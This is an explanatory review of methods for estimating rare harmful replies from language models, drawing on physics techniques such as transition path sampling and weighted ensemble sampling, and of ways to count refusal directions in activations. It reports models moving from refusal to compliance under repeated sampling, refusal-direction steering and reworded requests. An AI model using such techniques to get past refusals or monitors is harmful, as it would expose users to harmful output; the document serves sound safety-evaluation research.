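The simplest method, direct sampling, is to give the model the same prompt many times and keep the replies that matter. If a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 100,000, a million samples will contain about ten, and the resulting estimate of that probability will typically be off by 32%. A batch of 100,000 samples has a 37% chance of containing none. If only 1% of those harmful replies came from a different route, collecting ten examples of that route would take about 100 million samples.

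Such small probabilities matter because people use these models so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If each message had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there would be about 25,000 harmful replies a day.

Random sampling alone can also switch a model from refusal to compliance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, without using a jailbreak. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them across 10,000 random samples. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

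### Editing a text instead of starting again

Transition path sampling starts from a finished trajectory and repeatedly changes part of it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied it to text. It needs a score, φ, that measures how strongly a text shows the behaviour of interest. The procedure is:

1. Generate a complete reply and score it.
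2. Pick a token at random and delete everything after it.
3. Let the model write a new ending, and score the new text.
4. Accept the new text or keep the old one, according to the rule below.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The probability of accepting the new text is

min(1, exp[−λ(φ_new − φ_old)]).

The number λ sets the direction and strength of the push. With λ = −1, a text with a higher score always replaces the old one, and a text that scores one point lower replaces it 37% of the time. The rule doesn't include the model's probabilities because the model writes the endings, so likely endings already appear more often. If the texts can differ in length, the rule also has to multiply the exponential by the old length divided by the new one.

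After enough steps, the chain of texts follows the tilted distribution

p_λ(x) = e^(−λφ(x)) p(x) / Z(λ),

where p(x) is the model's ordinary probability of writing the text x, and Z(λ) is the number that makes the tilted probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a text scores 1 with probability 0.001 and otherwise scores 0. Setting λ to about −6.9 makes e^(−λφ) equal to about 1,000 for the rare texts that score 1, and 1 for the rest. Z is then 0.999 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 2, so about half of the tilted samples are rare texts. To undo the tilt, we give each rare text a weight of Z/1,000, or about 0.002. Multiplying their share of the samples, one half, by 0.002 gives the original probability of 0.001.

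In practice, a yes-or-no score like this works badly, because the chain gets no credit for coming closer. Dorman and colleagues recommend a graded substitute, such as a count of words that suggest a reply is unsafe. They also use several tilts, each of which covers part of the range of scores, and combine the samples by giving each text the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ_j [α_j e^(−λ_j φ(x)) / Z(λ_j)],

where α_j is the share of all samples that came from tilt λ_j. Nobody knows the values of Z in advance, but each is an average that the samples themselves can estimate, so software solves for all of them together. Neighbouring tilts must produce some of the same scores, because otherwise nothing connects their estimates.

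### Reaching further than direct sampling

Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. Their main prompt was the start of a story about a rhinoceros, and each continuation was 100 tokens long. They estimated how often the model would produce text that was unusually hard to read, and how often it would produce text to which it assigned an unusually high or low probability.

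For each of these two measures, direct sampling generated about 420 million tokens and transition path sampling generated a similar number. Transition path sampling produced about 8 million continuations, compared with 4.2 million for direct sampling, because each of its steps rewrites only about half of the text. It measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could. On four other prompts, it also found more extreme values than direct sampling in nearly every case.

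The estimates for the rarest texts are rough. Some changed by almost 100% when Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps. They think the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which is still useful when direct sampling finds no examples.

### An unexpected way to a high score

The readability score in this experiment was

4.71 × (characters / words) + 0.5 × (words / sentences) − 21.43.

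A high score should mean long words and long sentences, like those in a university textbook. But many of the highest-scoring stories repeated one syllable. One was about a friend called "Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" dozens of times without a space.

The formula explains why this works. A text with 80 characters, 20 words and two sentences scores 2.4. Replacing one four-letter word with a "word" of 104 letters raises the score to 26. Dorman and colleagues capped scores at 15, so one such word is more than enough to reach the cap. The model also assigned these stories fairly high probabilities, although their scores were far above those of its training data.

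Sampling revealed repetition without anyone having to suggest it in advance. A researcher who looked only for difficult vocabulary would have missed it. Dorman and colleagues then showed that a count of immediately repeated tokens could serve as an easily computed warning sign. But they examined only the texts, not the activations, so they didn't establish that repetition is a separate route in the sense used here.

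The example also shows a flaw in the score, because a story full of "ru" isn't difficult in the intended sense. A sampler that searches for harmful replies could likewise find harmless ones that the classifier mislabels as harmful. Someone has to read the samples to tell a new route from a scoring error.

### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another approach is to divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. Adaptive multilevel splitting starts with many samples and sets a threshold that some of them pass. It discards the rest, copies the samples that passed, varies the copies and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The probability of the rare event is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. Pigeon and colleagues used this method to collect the rotations of a water molecule, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies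 the same principle to language models.

van Erp (2007), in *Efficient path sampling on multiple reaction channels*, gives an example with six thresholds, each of which one trajectory in ten passes. The whole event has a probability of one in a million, so direct simulation of a million trajectories would produce about one success. Running 100 trajectories at each level takes 600 in total and produces about ten successes.

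Weighted ensemble sampling, which physicists introduced in 1996, also copies promising samples but keeps some of the others. Liu and colleagues brought it to language models in October 2026. Their method generates many replies to one prompt at once. Each partial reply, or "walker", has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, the method sorts the walkers into bins by their estimated chance of reaching the rare outcome. It then copies walkers in the sparse bins (splitting) and removes walkers from the crowded ones (merging), so that each occupied bin has about the same number.

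Suppose 100 walkers start with a weight of 0.01 each. At the first checkpoint, 96 look harmless and four look suspicious. After resampling, each bin has 50 walkers. The harmless ones now weigh 0.96/50 = 0.0192 each and the suspicious ones 0.04/50 = 0.0008 each. If five of the suspicious walkers end in a harmful reply and no others do, the estimated probability of a harmful reply is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004. At the same rate of five in 50, direct sampling would usually have found no harmful reply, because it would have continued only four suspicious ones.

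The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many runs, whatever coordinate defines the bins. If a walker has weight w in a bin with total weight W, each of the n new walkers copies it with probability w/W and receives a weight of W/n. The expected total weight of its copies is

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w,

so resampling neither adds nor removes weight on average. The tokens also always come from the original model.

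### What should define the bins?

A poor coordinate makes individual runs less reliable, even though their average is still correct. Liu and colleagues show that, with many walkers, each checkpoint adds to the variance in proportion to

Σ_b (π_b² / α_b)(U_b + V_b).

For bin b, π_b is the chance that an ordinary reply would be in it, and α_b is the share of walkers the method assigns to it. V_b measures how much the committor varies between the texts in the bin, and U_b measures how much the next stretch of writing typically changes the committor. The best bins therefore group texts with similar committors.

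Liu and colleagues compared a one-dimensional coordinate with multidimensional ones. For the one-dimensional coordinate, they scored the partial reply with the same classifier that judges the finished one. For the multidimensional coordinates, they clustered activations to form the bins during the first part of the reply, then switched to the score. The idea is that a short text may contain nothing harmful yet, while the activations may already carry information about what will follow.

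They first tested this on toxic stories from a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, the event had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. They repeated each method roughly 40 times, with 14,336 samples per run:

| What defined the bins | Spread between runs (per 100,000) | Runs that found no event | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
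| Score only | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3 at the latest token, then score | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layer 3 and the final layer at the latest token, then score | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4 averaged over the reply, then score | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

An efficiency of 2.16 means that direct sampling would need 2.16 times as many samples for the same accuracy. Weighted ensemble sampling did worse than direct sampling when it used the score alone. With the best multidimensional coordinates, it did about twice as well as direct sampling, but these coordinates were selected from a larger set, so part of their advantage may be luck. Even with the best coordinates, the spread between runs was larger than the probability being estimated, so one run could give only a rough estimate.

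Liu and colleagues also compare the methods by the error of their average estimates, which was 49.7% for the score alone and as low as 1.0% with activations. These figures mean little because the reference value comes from about 13 toxic stories in just over a million samples. It could easily be off by 28%, and the averages are at least as uncertain.

The second test used harmful requests and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with five runs of 1,024 samples per method:

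| Type of request | Reference probability | Score only | Activations, then score | Typical error of direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.77% ± 0.41 | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.06% ± 1.18 | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.40% ± 0.15 | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

Using activations brought the average closer to the reference in all three cases. But the last column, calculated from the reference probabilities, suggests that direct sampling would have been about as precise for the two more common events. The activation-based runs varied clearly less only for illegal goods, the rarest event.

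More dimensions did not always help. On the rhinoceros prompt, the score alone came closest to the reference, with an error of 0.6%, compared with 2.0% to 14.4% for three activation-based versions. But the reference could be off by about 15%, so no version was clearly best. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, so that nearly seven times as many stories counted as toxic, the activation-based versions were off by 1.2% to 2.1% and the score alone by 14.1%. Activations therefore look useful as a coordinate, but how much they help depends on the prompt and the event.

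### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues take a different approach. They steer the model along a refusal direction so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the steering. If q(x) is the probability that the steered model writes the reply x, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, their estimate is the average of

h(x) × p(x) / q(x).

A harmful reply that steering makes 1,000 times as likely counts as one thousandth of a reply. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and the estimates mostly agreed with those from direct sampling, which used 10 to 20 times as many samples.

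However, steering can easily miss a route that nobody has seen. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply twice in 10,000 attempts, once by each of two routes. Steering raises the first route to 50% but leaves the second at 1 in 10,000. In 95% of runs, 500 samples would contain no examples of the second route. The estimate would then be about 1 in 10,000, half the true value, and it would look precise because the replies would be consistent with each other. In the other runs, a single reply by the second route would make the estimate about ten times too large. The method is still unbiased because these errors average out over many runs.

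Angell and colleagues' estimates agreed with direct sampling, which suggests that this wasn't a large problem for the more common events they could check. They also report much smaller probabilities that direct sampling can't verify, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4.

Liu and colleagues found a related problem when they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the earlier samples. Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the probability of the broader event by 58%, and another method that guides the model towards a chosen event underestimated it by 61%. Both methods had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. *Stochastic Control Policies for Robust Molecular Transition Path Sampling* (2026) notes a similar problem in chemistry, where networks trained to generate transitions can settle on only some of the available routes.

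### Samplers that stay on one route

Transition path sampling can also get trapped in one route, because each new trajectory is a modified copy of the last. *Weighted Ensemble Path Sampling for Multiple Reaction Channels* (Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman, 2009) reports measurements of this for a simulated particle that could cross between two wells by either of two channels. When the energy barrier between the channels was about three times the typical thermal energy, the sampler changed channel about once every 10,000 paths. With a barrier of about ten times the thermal energy, it changed about once every 5 million paths. After a million paths, it still gave the wrong distribution of crossing times.

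Sampling text has a similar problem. In a 100-token reply, a random cut falls early enough to change the fifth token only about 5% of the time. Such an early cut also discards nearly everything that gave the old text its high score, so the sampler will probably reject the new text. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence of a model's reasoning can decide whether it complies, so transition path sampling could be weakest where routes separate. Dorman and colleagues also report that strongly tilted chains often got stuck in repetitive text.

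Zhang and colleagues found both channels at once using weighted ensemble sampling. They then applied the method to alanine dipeptide, sorting paths into four types by how two angles rotated. At 500 kelvin, the method estimated that 67.4% of paths were of the most common type, compared with 64.1% in direct simulation. At 300 kelvin, where direct simulation would have taken too long, it estimated 86.2% for that type and 12.3% for the next most common.

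A run on a language model could lose a route, even though Zhang and colleagues say that their method cannot be trapped. Their simulated molecules kept starting new transitions, whereas a model writes a reply only once, from start to finish. Van Erp describes how a sampler that moves only forwards can fail when one channel looks promising at first but is a dead end, and the channel that leads to success starts with fewer trajectories. If the sampler drops all the trajectories in the successful channel, it can't get them back.

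In the earlier example, 96 harmless-looking walkers were reduced to 50. If just one of them was on a route that looks harmless until late in the reply, it would have a 59% chance of disappearing at that checkpoint. When it survived, its larger weight would make up for the runs in which it vanished, so the average over runs would be correct, but most runs would miss the route. A coordinate that puts this walker in its own bin would protect it, and activations might provide one even when the score can't.

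### Remedies from physics

The simplest remedy is to start several chains independently. Dorman and colleagues ran parallel chains at every tilt and discarded tilts at which the chains disagreed. Comparing chains can show that they are stuck in different places, but not that they have all missed the same route. If a route accounts for 1% of the possible starting texts, ten random starts will all miss it about 90% of the time.

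Replica exchange connects the chains. Weakly tilted chains move around freely, while strongly tilted ones concentrate on rare texts. From time to time, the sampler proposes to swap the texts of two chains, and accepts with probability

min(1, exp[(λ_i − λ_j)(φ_i − φ_j)]).

Suppose a strongly tilted chain (λ = −1) has a text that scores 12, and a weakly tilted one (λ = −0.2) has a text that scores 9. An attempt to swap the two texts succeeds 9% of the time. If the weakly tilted chain's text scores 13 instead, the swap always succeeds. Through swaps, a strongly tilted chain can receive a text from another route without passing through the unlikely texts in between.

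Dorman and colleagues proposed this for their stuck chains but did not test it. It should add little computation, since they already run several tilts and know the scores. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) uses a similar method to improve a language model's reasoning, and its swaps need no extra runs of the model. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) gives swap rules for texts tilted by a reward. Neither paper is aimed at rare harmful behaviour. Van Erp's version for molecules swaps between simulations that must reach different thresholds, so the more advanced trajectories can help the others change channel.

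A third remedy uses the committor to decide where to change a trajectory. In molecular simulations, researchers often pick a state and run the simulation forwards and backwards in time from it, which they call shooting. If the state's committor is q and both runs are random, the chance that they end in different stable states is 2q(1 − q). This chance is 50% at q = 0.5 but 18% at q = 0.1, so shooting from states near the halfway point produces successful transitions most often.

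Negedly, Falkner and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning*, trained one network to estimate the committor and another to generate new states where it is near 0.5. Because these states don't come from the previous trajectory, the next trajectory can follow a different channel. On a particle with two channels and a simulated chain of seven units, the method was orders of magnitude more efficient than ordinary transition path sampling. But it needs starting examples, some of which came from ordinary transition path sampling, and it is unlikely to find a route missing from them.

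A language model can't write backwards, but researchers could choose cuts just before the few tokens that change the committor most. To keep the sampling correct, they would multiply the ratio in the acceptance rule by the chance of choosing that cut in the new text, divided by the chance of choosing it in the old one. Finding those tokens without much computation is difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the committor would be the ideal guide, but its value before the first token is the probability researchers want to estimate. A rough approximation can still help, as the activation-based bins do.

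### Searching for several paths at once

Some methods deliberately look for different routes. *Simultaneous sampling of multiple transition channels using adaptive paths of collective variables* (2021) runs several searches in parallel and makes them repel each other, because searches that start from the same guess would normally all find the same path. For text, researchers could lower the score of replies whose activations resemble those of a known route, then correct for the change with the same kind of weights as before.

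*Following the Committor Flow* starts from many states with a committor near 0.5 and follows the steepest change in the committor to each end. It then clusters the resulting paths and merges those that the molecule often moves between. It reports 21 pathways for trialanine, a small molecule with many intermediate shapes. An earlier study had found five, and the new method did not recover the slowest of them.

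In *All Paths All at Once*, Chang (2026) sends linked random walkers between two stable states and then refines the paths they find. In a test with two known routes, the search found both, but Chang says this does not establish "exhaustive discovery". Chang ran only one search per system, so the results can't show how often the search would miss a route.

### Prompts, scorers and missing routes

Most of these methods study one prompt at a time, but small changes to a prompt can affect the reply more than random sampling does. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to create jailbreaks. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama 3.1's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A route that is very rare with one wording could therefore be common with another.

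Earlier work reviewed by Liu and colleagues does vary the prompt. Wu and Hilton (2025) chose a single rare output token and estimated how often prompts from a given distribution would produce it. Jones and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of many prompts separately and extrapolated to the much larger number that a model would receive in use. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and their forecast closely matched the worst risks in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests. The match is therefore little evidence about unfamiliar routes, as with the random splits used to test detectors. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) comes closer to searching for new routes, because it samples prompts and replies together at increasing levels of severity.

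Every method also needs a scorer, and small scoring errors matter more when the event is rare. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 10,000 samples would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. The judge that Angell and colleagues used probably does better than this. With another model, Olmo 3, it flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests, which implies an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 if every flag was wrong, and a lower rate if some were right. But even at 1 in 50,000, false alarms would outnumber real events by about 20 to 1 if the event had a probability of one in a million. A scorer can also miss a route if it doesn't classify the resulting replies as harmful.

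Even with a perfect scorer and a fixed prompt, a sampler can rule out only routes that produce more than a certain share of harmful replies. A sample of 300 independent harmful replies has about a 5% chance of missing a route that produces 1% of such replies, and a 74% chance of missing one that produces 0.1%. Replies from a chain that repeatedly edits the same text are far from independent, so 300 of them might provide only as much information as a few independent ones.

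## How many coordinates does a switch need?

The number of coordinates a switch needs depends on what they are used for. The committor, a single nonlinear function of the internal state, is enough to predict which of two outcomes will follow. Identifying the route usually takes at least one more coordinate, and describing the routes with linear directions can take even more. Published counts of directions in language models range from one to more than 250, largely because the methods measure different things.

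Suppose refusals lie within 1 unit of the origin in three dimensions, and six routes to compliance end at (±4, 0, 0), (0, ±4, 0) and (0, 0, ±4). Distance from the origin predicts whether the model refuses or complies, a label from 1 to 6 identifies the route, and describing all six endpoints takes three directions. A detector with two thresholds needs only one direction to separate refusal from compliance. Projected onto the unit vector along (1, 1, 1), the compliance endpoints score 2.31 or −2.31, while refusals score between −1 and 1.

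A count of coordinates means little without a rule for how the detector may use the numbers. Even the distance and the route can be combined into one number by multiplying the route's label by 10 and adding the distance. A fair count has to exclude such tricks, for example by requiring each coordinate to change smoothly with the state.

### The committor test

*Folding mechanism of a polymer chain with short-range attractions* (2015) gives the standard for prediction: all states with the same value of a perfect coordinate have the same committor. Chemists check this by comparing the committors of states that share a value, as described earlier for the halfway point, but the test also works at other values and with several coordinates fixed together. The committor estimates should form one narrow peak, though not necessarily at 0.5. A wide or two-peaked distribution means the coordinates leave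 out something that affects the committor.

For a language model, the states could be 100 unfinished replies, each with a probe score of about 0.7. Half of them might end in compliance 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, for an average of 50%.

The remaining variance puts a number on what the score leaves out:

V(z) = E[(q − E[q | z])²].

Here q is the committor, z is the list of coordinates, and E[q | z] is the average committor of all states with those coordinate values. In the example, every reply's committor is 0.4 away from the average, so V is 0.4² = 0.16. If the harm signal is high in one half of the replies and low in the other, adding it as a second coordinate reduces V to 0.

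Limited sampling also spreads out the estimates. With 20 continuations per reply and a true committor of 0.5, the estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.11 even if the coordinates were perfect. To correct for this, researchers can subtract the average of p(1 − p)/(n − 1) from the observed variance, where p is the share of a reply's n continuations that end in compliance.

### When to add a coordinate

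A useless coordinate will usually seem to reduce the variance a little in the data used to fit it, so it is safer to test each candidate on held-out texts. Researchers fit one predictor with the current coordinates and another with the candidate added, then compare their errors on those texts. They keep the candidate only if the error falls by clearly more than its statistical uncertainty.

This comparison needs just one continuation per text. If y is 1 for compliance and 0 for refusal, and f(z) is the predicted probability, then

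E[(y − f(z))²] = E[q(1 − q)] + E[(q − f(z))²].

The first term is the randomness of sampling, which is the same for every set of coordinates. So any real difference between two predictors must come from the second term, which equals V(z) if f is the best possible predictor.

Chemists have used held-out data in this way. *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* (2020) sampled 2,000 states of alanine dipeptide, ran 100 short simulations from each, and used half of the states for training and half for testing. With language models, the split should follow the same rules as leave-one-route-out validation.

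### Likelihood with a penalty

In 2006, Baron Peters and Bernhardt Trout introduced a way to compare many candidate coordinates without estimating each state's committor separately. The method combines the candidates into one number,

r = α₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α_m z_m,

and converts it into a predicted committor, p(r) = ½(1 + tanh r). It then chooses the weights α that make the observed outcomes most likely. The likelihood L is the product of p(r) over all runs that reached B and 1 − p(r) over all runs that reached A. This is logistic regression, so a linear probe trained on sampled outcomes does essentially the same thing.

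An extra coordinate can never lower the best achievable likelihood, so researchers usually subtract a penalty of ½ ln N from the log-likelihood for each coordinate, where N is the number of data points. With 1,000 points the penalty is 3.45, so a new coordinate has to make the data about 32 times as likely to be worth adding.

The method can rank only the candidates that researchers include. Ma and Li also point out that its original sampling scheme concentrates on states near the halfway point. A coordinate that ranks highest there may do poorly elsewhere.

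### Crystals that need one coordinate or three

When a liquid freezes, small solid clusters form and either dissolve or keep growing. The committor is the chance that a cluster will grow until the whole sample is solid. Classical theory assumes that the cluster's size is enough to predict this chance.

Cluster size works as a single coordinate for the freezing of pure nickel. Díaz Leines and Rogal (2018), in *Maximum Likelihood Analysis of Reaction Coordinates during Solidification in Ni*, ranked ten single coordinates and five pairs by penalised likelihood. They scaled the scores so that the size of the largest solid cluster, including its partly ordered surface, scored 1. Counting only the crystalline atoms scored 0.86, and counting only atoms in the final crystal structure scored 0.79. The best pair scored 0.95, so adding a second coordinate did not help. Freezing happens in two steps,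 with a partly ordered region forming before the crystal, but the cluster's total size includes both regions.

The alloy Ni₃Al is different. *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* considered 22 candidates, which covered the cluster's size, crystal structure, chemical composition and chemical order. Instead of likelihood scores, it used committor distributions, with 100 simulations from each cluster:

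| Coordinates held fixed | Clusters | Committor distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Size (427 atoms) | 100 | Spread from 0 to 1 |
| Size (about 320 atoms), high crystallinity | 214 | Spread from 0 to 1, with slightly more near both ends |
| The same, plus high chemical order | 55 | Sharp peak near 1 |
| The same, plus low chemical order | 54 | Sharp peak near 0 |

The researchers found from the distribution of committor values that size alone was a worse coordinate than the average of 0.5 at 427 atoms had suggested. They then fixed size and crystallinity and checked how the other 20 candidates correlated with the committor. Only the two measures of chemical order helped. These measure how closely the arrangement of nickel and aluminium atoms matches that of the most stable crystal.

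The evidence for three coordinates covers only small, compact clusters with high or low chemical order. In larger, less crystalline clusters, chemical order correlated much more weakly with the committor.

The alloy also has at least two routes, since clusters tend to build up one of two competing crystal structures. But chemical order separates growing clusters from dissolving ones even among compact clusters dominated by one of these structures, so it isn't a label for the route. The number of coordinates needed for prediction can therefore differ from the number of routes.

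Table salt is the opposite case, with several routes but only one coordinate. Minh and Sarupria (2026), in *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism*, simulated salt crystallising from water at three concentrations and collected 3,992 successful trajectories. In some, the crystal grew together with the surrounding clump of ions. In others, a large disordered clump formed first and crystallised later. These routes are two ends of a continuous range. At every concentration, a single nonlinear coordinate, the crystal's size multiplied by its crystallinity, gave committor distributions that peaked near 0.5 at the halfway point. This coordinate predicts whether the crystal will grow but doesn't measure the size of the disordered clump, which distinguishes the routes.

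Minh and Sarupria also used the penalty to reject a model that gave size and crystallinity separate weights. This argument is weaker than their committor test. At the lowest concentration, size alone scored −0.00434. The highest possible log-likelihood is 0, so no second coordinate could have improved the score enough to offset the penalty of 1.71. The score was so close to 0 because the method weights each state by its probability, and nearly all the weight went to tiny clusters that almost certainly dissolve. This was less of a problem at the highest concentration, where the product scored −2.02 and the two-weight model −2.03, so the simpler model does look sufficient there.

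A study of rare harmful replies could have the same problem if it weighted texts by their probability. Counting 100 tokens from one reply as 100 independent data points would be the opposite mistake, and would make the penalty too easy to overcome. Testing on held-out prompts avoids having to choose N.

### Compressing many routes into two numbers

If researchers already know N routes, they can describe any state by its progress along each route, sᵢ, and its distance from each route, zᵢ. That takes 2N numbers. PathMap, a method from *Simultaneous sampling of multiple transition channels using adaptive paths of collective variables*, compresses them into two:

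average progress = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

nearest route = Σ wᵢ i / Σ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is close to 1 for a nearby route and close to 0 for a distant one. With the paper's settings for a small peptide, wᵢ is 1 / (1 + zᵢ⁸).

Suppose a state is 0.5 units from route 1, 1.2 from route 2 and 2 from route 3, and its progress along them is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The weights are 0.996, 0.189 and 0.004. The weighted averages are 0.42 for progress and 1.17 for route number, so the state is mainly on route 1.

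The peptide has three angles that each flip once, in any order, which gives six routes and 12 numbers. On the two-dimensional map, three channels leave the starting shape, split into six and merge into three again before the end.

The researchers numbered the routes by hand, and the order matters because the map places the routes along a line. Routes 1 and 2 share their first intermediate shape, as do routes 3 and 4, and routes 5 and 6. Later, route 1 merges with 3, 2 with 5, and 4 with 6. Routes 2 and 5 then share a shape with a route number of 3.5, which places it between routes 3 and 4, although neither of those routes passes through it.

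Renumbering can't fully solve this. If we connect every pair of routes that share a shape, the six routes form a ring: 1, 2, 5, 6, 4, 3 and back to 1. To place the ring on a line, we have to cut it between two neighbouring routes, which puts them at opposite ends. Their shared shape would then appear in the middle of the line. Recording a position on a ring smoothly takes two numbers, or three if we also record progress. If N routes are all equally far apart, preserving those distances takes N − 1 numbers, which is also the most needed to specify the probabilities of N outcomes.

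A state on an unknown route causes a different problem. If it is 3 units away from all six known routes, its weights are tiny but equal, so its route number is also 3.5. To avoid mistaking it for a state between routes 3 and 4, a monitor would also have to keep the total weight, which is almost 0 for a state far from every known route. The older approach measures distance from a single reference path. It can detect that a state is off that path, but it can't distinguish between two other routes at the same distance.

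### Removing directions until a probe fails

To count directions in a language model, researchers often train a probe, remove its direction from the activations, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until the new probe does no better than guessing, and take the number of removals as the count.

Jiang (2026) did this in *Refit the Probe* with small models of several architectures. One task was to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s was odd or even. Although this is a single yes-or-no fact, the average count of removals ranged from 66 to the limit of 100, depending on the architecture, in activations with 128 entries. In two larger pretrained models, whose activations had 768 entries, 256 removals reduced the probe to guessing in only 4 of 16 runs.

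The count can be high because a model stores the same information more than once. If an activation is (y, y), removing the first entry leaves a copy in the second. The count also varied between training runs, averaging 72 with a standard deviation of 35 across four runs of one architecture. One of these models needed only 23 removals and still solved the task perfectly well afterwards, so the count doesn't show how many directions the model needs for the task.

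Removing many directions can also damage a model generally. On a task about nested brackets, removing 100 random directions reduced the models' accuracy above chance by 31% to 64%. Jiang therefore compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

A more basic objection is that the count depends on how the model encodes information. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, proved this with two independent random numbers, S and N, and a label that depends only on the sign of S. If the activation is (S, N), the probe uses the first entry. Removing that entry leaves only N, which carries no information about the label, so the count is 1.

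Now suppose the activation is (S + N, N), which contains the same information. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Removing this direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. A new probe can still guess the label about 65% of the time, so the count is 2, even though only one number, S, matters. Subtracting S from the first entry instead leaves (N, N) and erases the label in one step.

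### The rank of the displacements

Another approach starts from known routes. For each route, researchers calculate a displacement, which is the mean activation when the model complies by that route minus the mean activation when it refuses. The rank of these displacements is the smallest number of directions that can be combined to produce them all. For example, the displacements (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) have rank 2, because the third is half the sum of the other two.

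The rank can't exceed the number of groups in the data. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in language models, subtracts the overall average from the group means. This lowers the maximum by one, so a concept with ten possible values can have a rank of at most nine. The paper also compares the variation it finds with what noise alone would produce. Without this comparison, the measured rank would nearly always be the maximum, because random errors make every displacement slightly different.

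For refusal, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, a forum post, reports that larger reasoning models have more refusal directions.

### An estimate for correct answers

Apart from estimates for refusal, the most detailed 2026 estimate is for answer correctness. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using questions that invite common misconceptions. They projected activations onto the directions most related to correctness and trained a probe on the projections. The probe did best with 2 to 8 directions, depending on the model. In the smallest model, AUROC was 0.718 with one direction, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32.

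A linear probe on eight projections still uses a single direction in the original space, so this doesn't mean that predicting correctness takes 2 to 8 numbers. The extra projections helped the probe find a slightly better direction, but the first projection alone came within 0.024 to 0.068 of the best AUROC in every model.

Cho and colleagues also intervened on five of the models. They learned a set of directions, swapped the components along them between a correct and an incorrect answer, and checked whether the predicted correctness flipped. This worked best with one to five directions. That number is closer to a count of what controls the model's internal judgement of an answer, but it doesn't show how many routes lead to a wrong answer.

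### Why the counts disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Repeated removal is meant to find every copy of the information, while a probe needs only one good copy. Rank describes differences between known groups, and concept cones, described earlier, count directions that can each control refusal. But the same method can also give different counts for the same switch.

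Noise in small samples is one reason a single route can look like several. Suppose again that each of an activation's 2,304 entries varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of 100 activations would typically be off by 4.8 units, more than a displacement of 4. Two estimates of the same displacement from separate samples would have a cosine of only about 0.4 and could be mistaken for two routes. Real activations are usually less noisy than this, and the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found barely changed when they drew new samples of prompts. To check for noise, researchers can shuffle the route labels many times and count only the directions that are stronger than those in the shuffled data.

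A small sample can raise or lower the count. If it leaves a probe's direction off by 30 degrees, removing that direction leaves half of the original displacement for the next probe to find, which raises the removal count. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, a small sample would instead favour fewer directions, because the probe would have too few labels to make good use of the weaker ones.

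Correlated directions make the answer depend on how researchers count. Suppose every pair of Joad and colleagues' 11 refusal directions had a cosine of exactly 0.5, which is close to the typical value in Gemma. The rank would be 11. But one shared direction would account for 55% of the total squared length, and each of the other ten for less than 5%. A common measure of the effective number of dimensions,

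(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the squared length along direction i, would give about 3. So the same 11 vectors could support a claim of one main direction, about three effective ones or 11 independent ones.

Finally, no method can count a direction that matters only on routes missing from the data. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on the misconception questions had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on another dataset of false answers. Probes retrained on that dataset had an AUROC of 0.99. The directions from the two datasets were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine of 0.08, so a count based on either dataset alone would have missed the other's direction.

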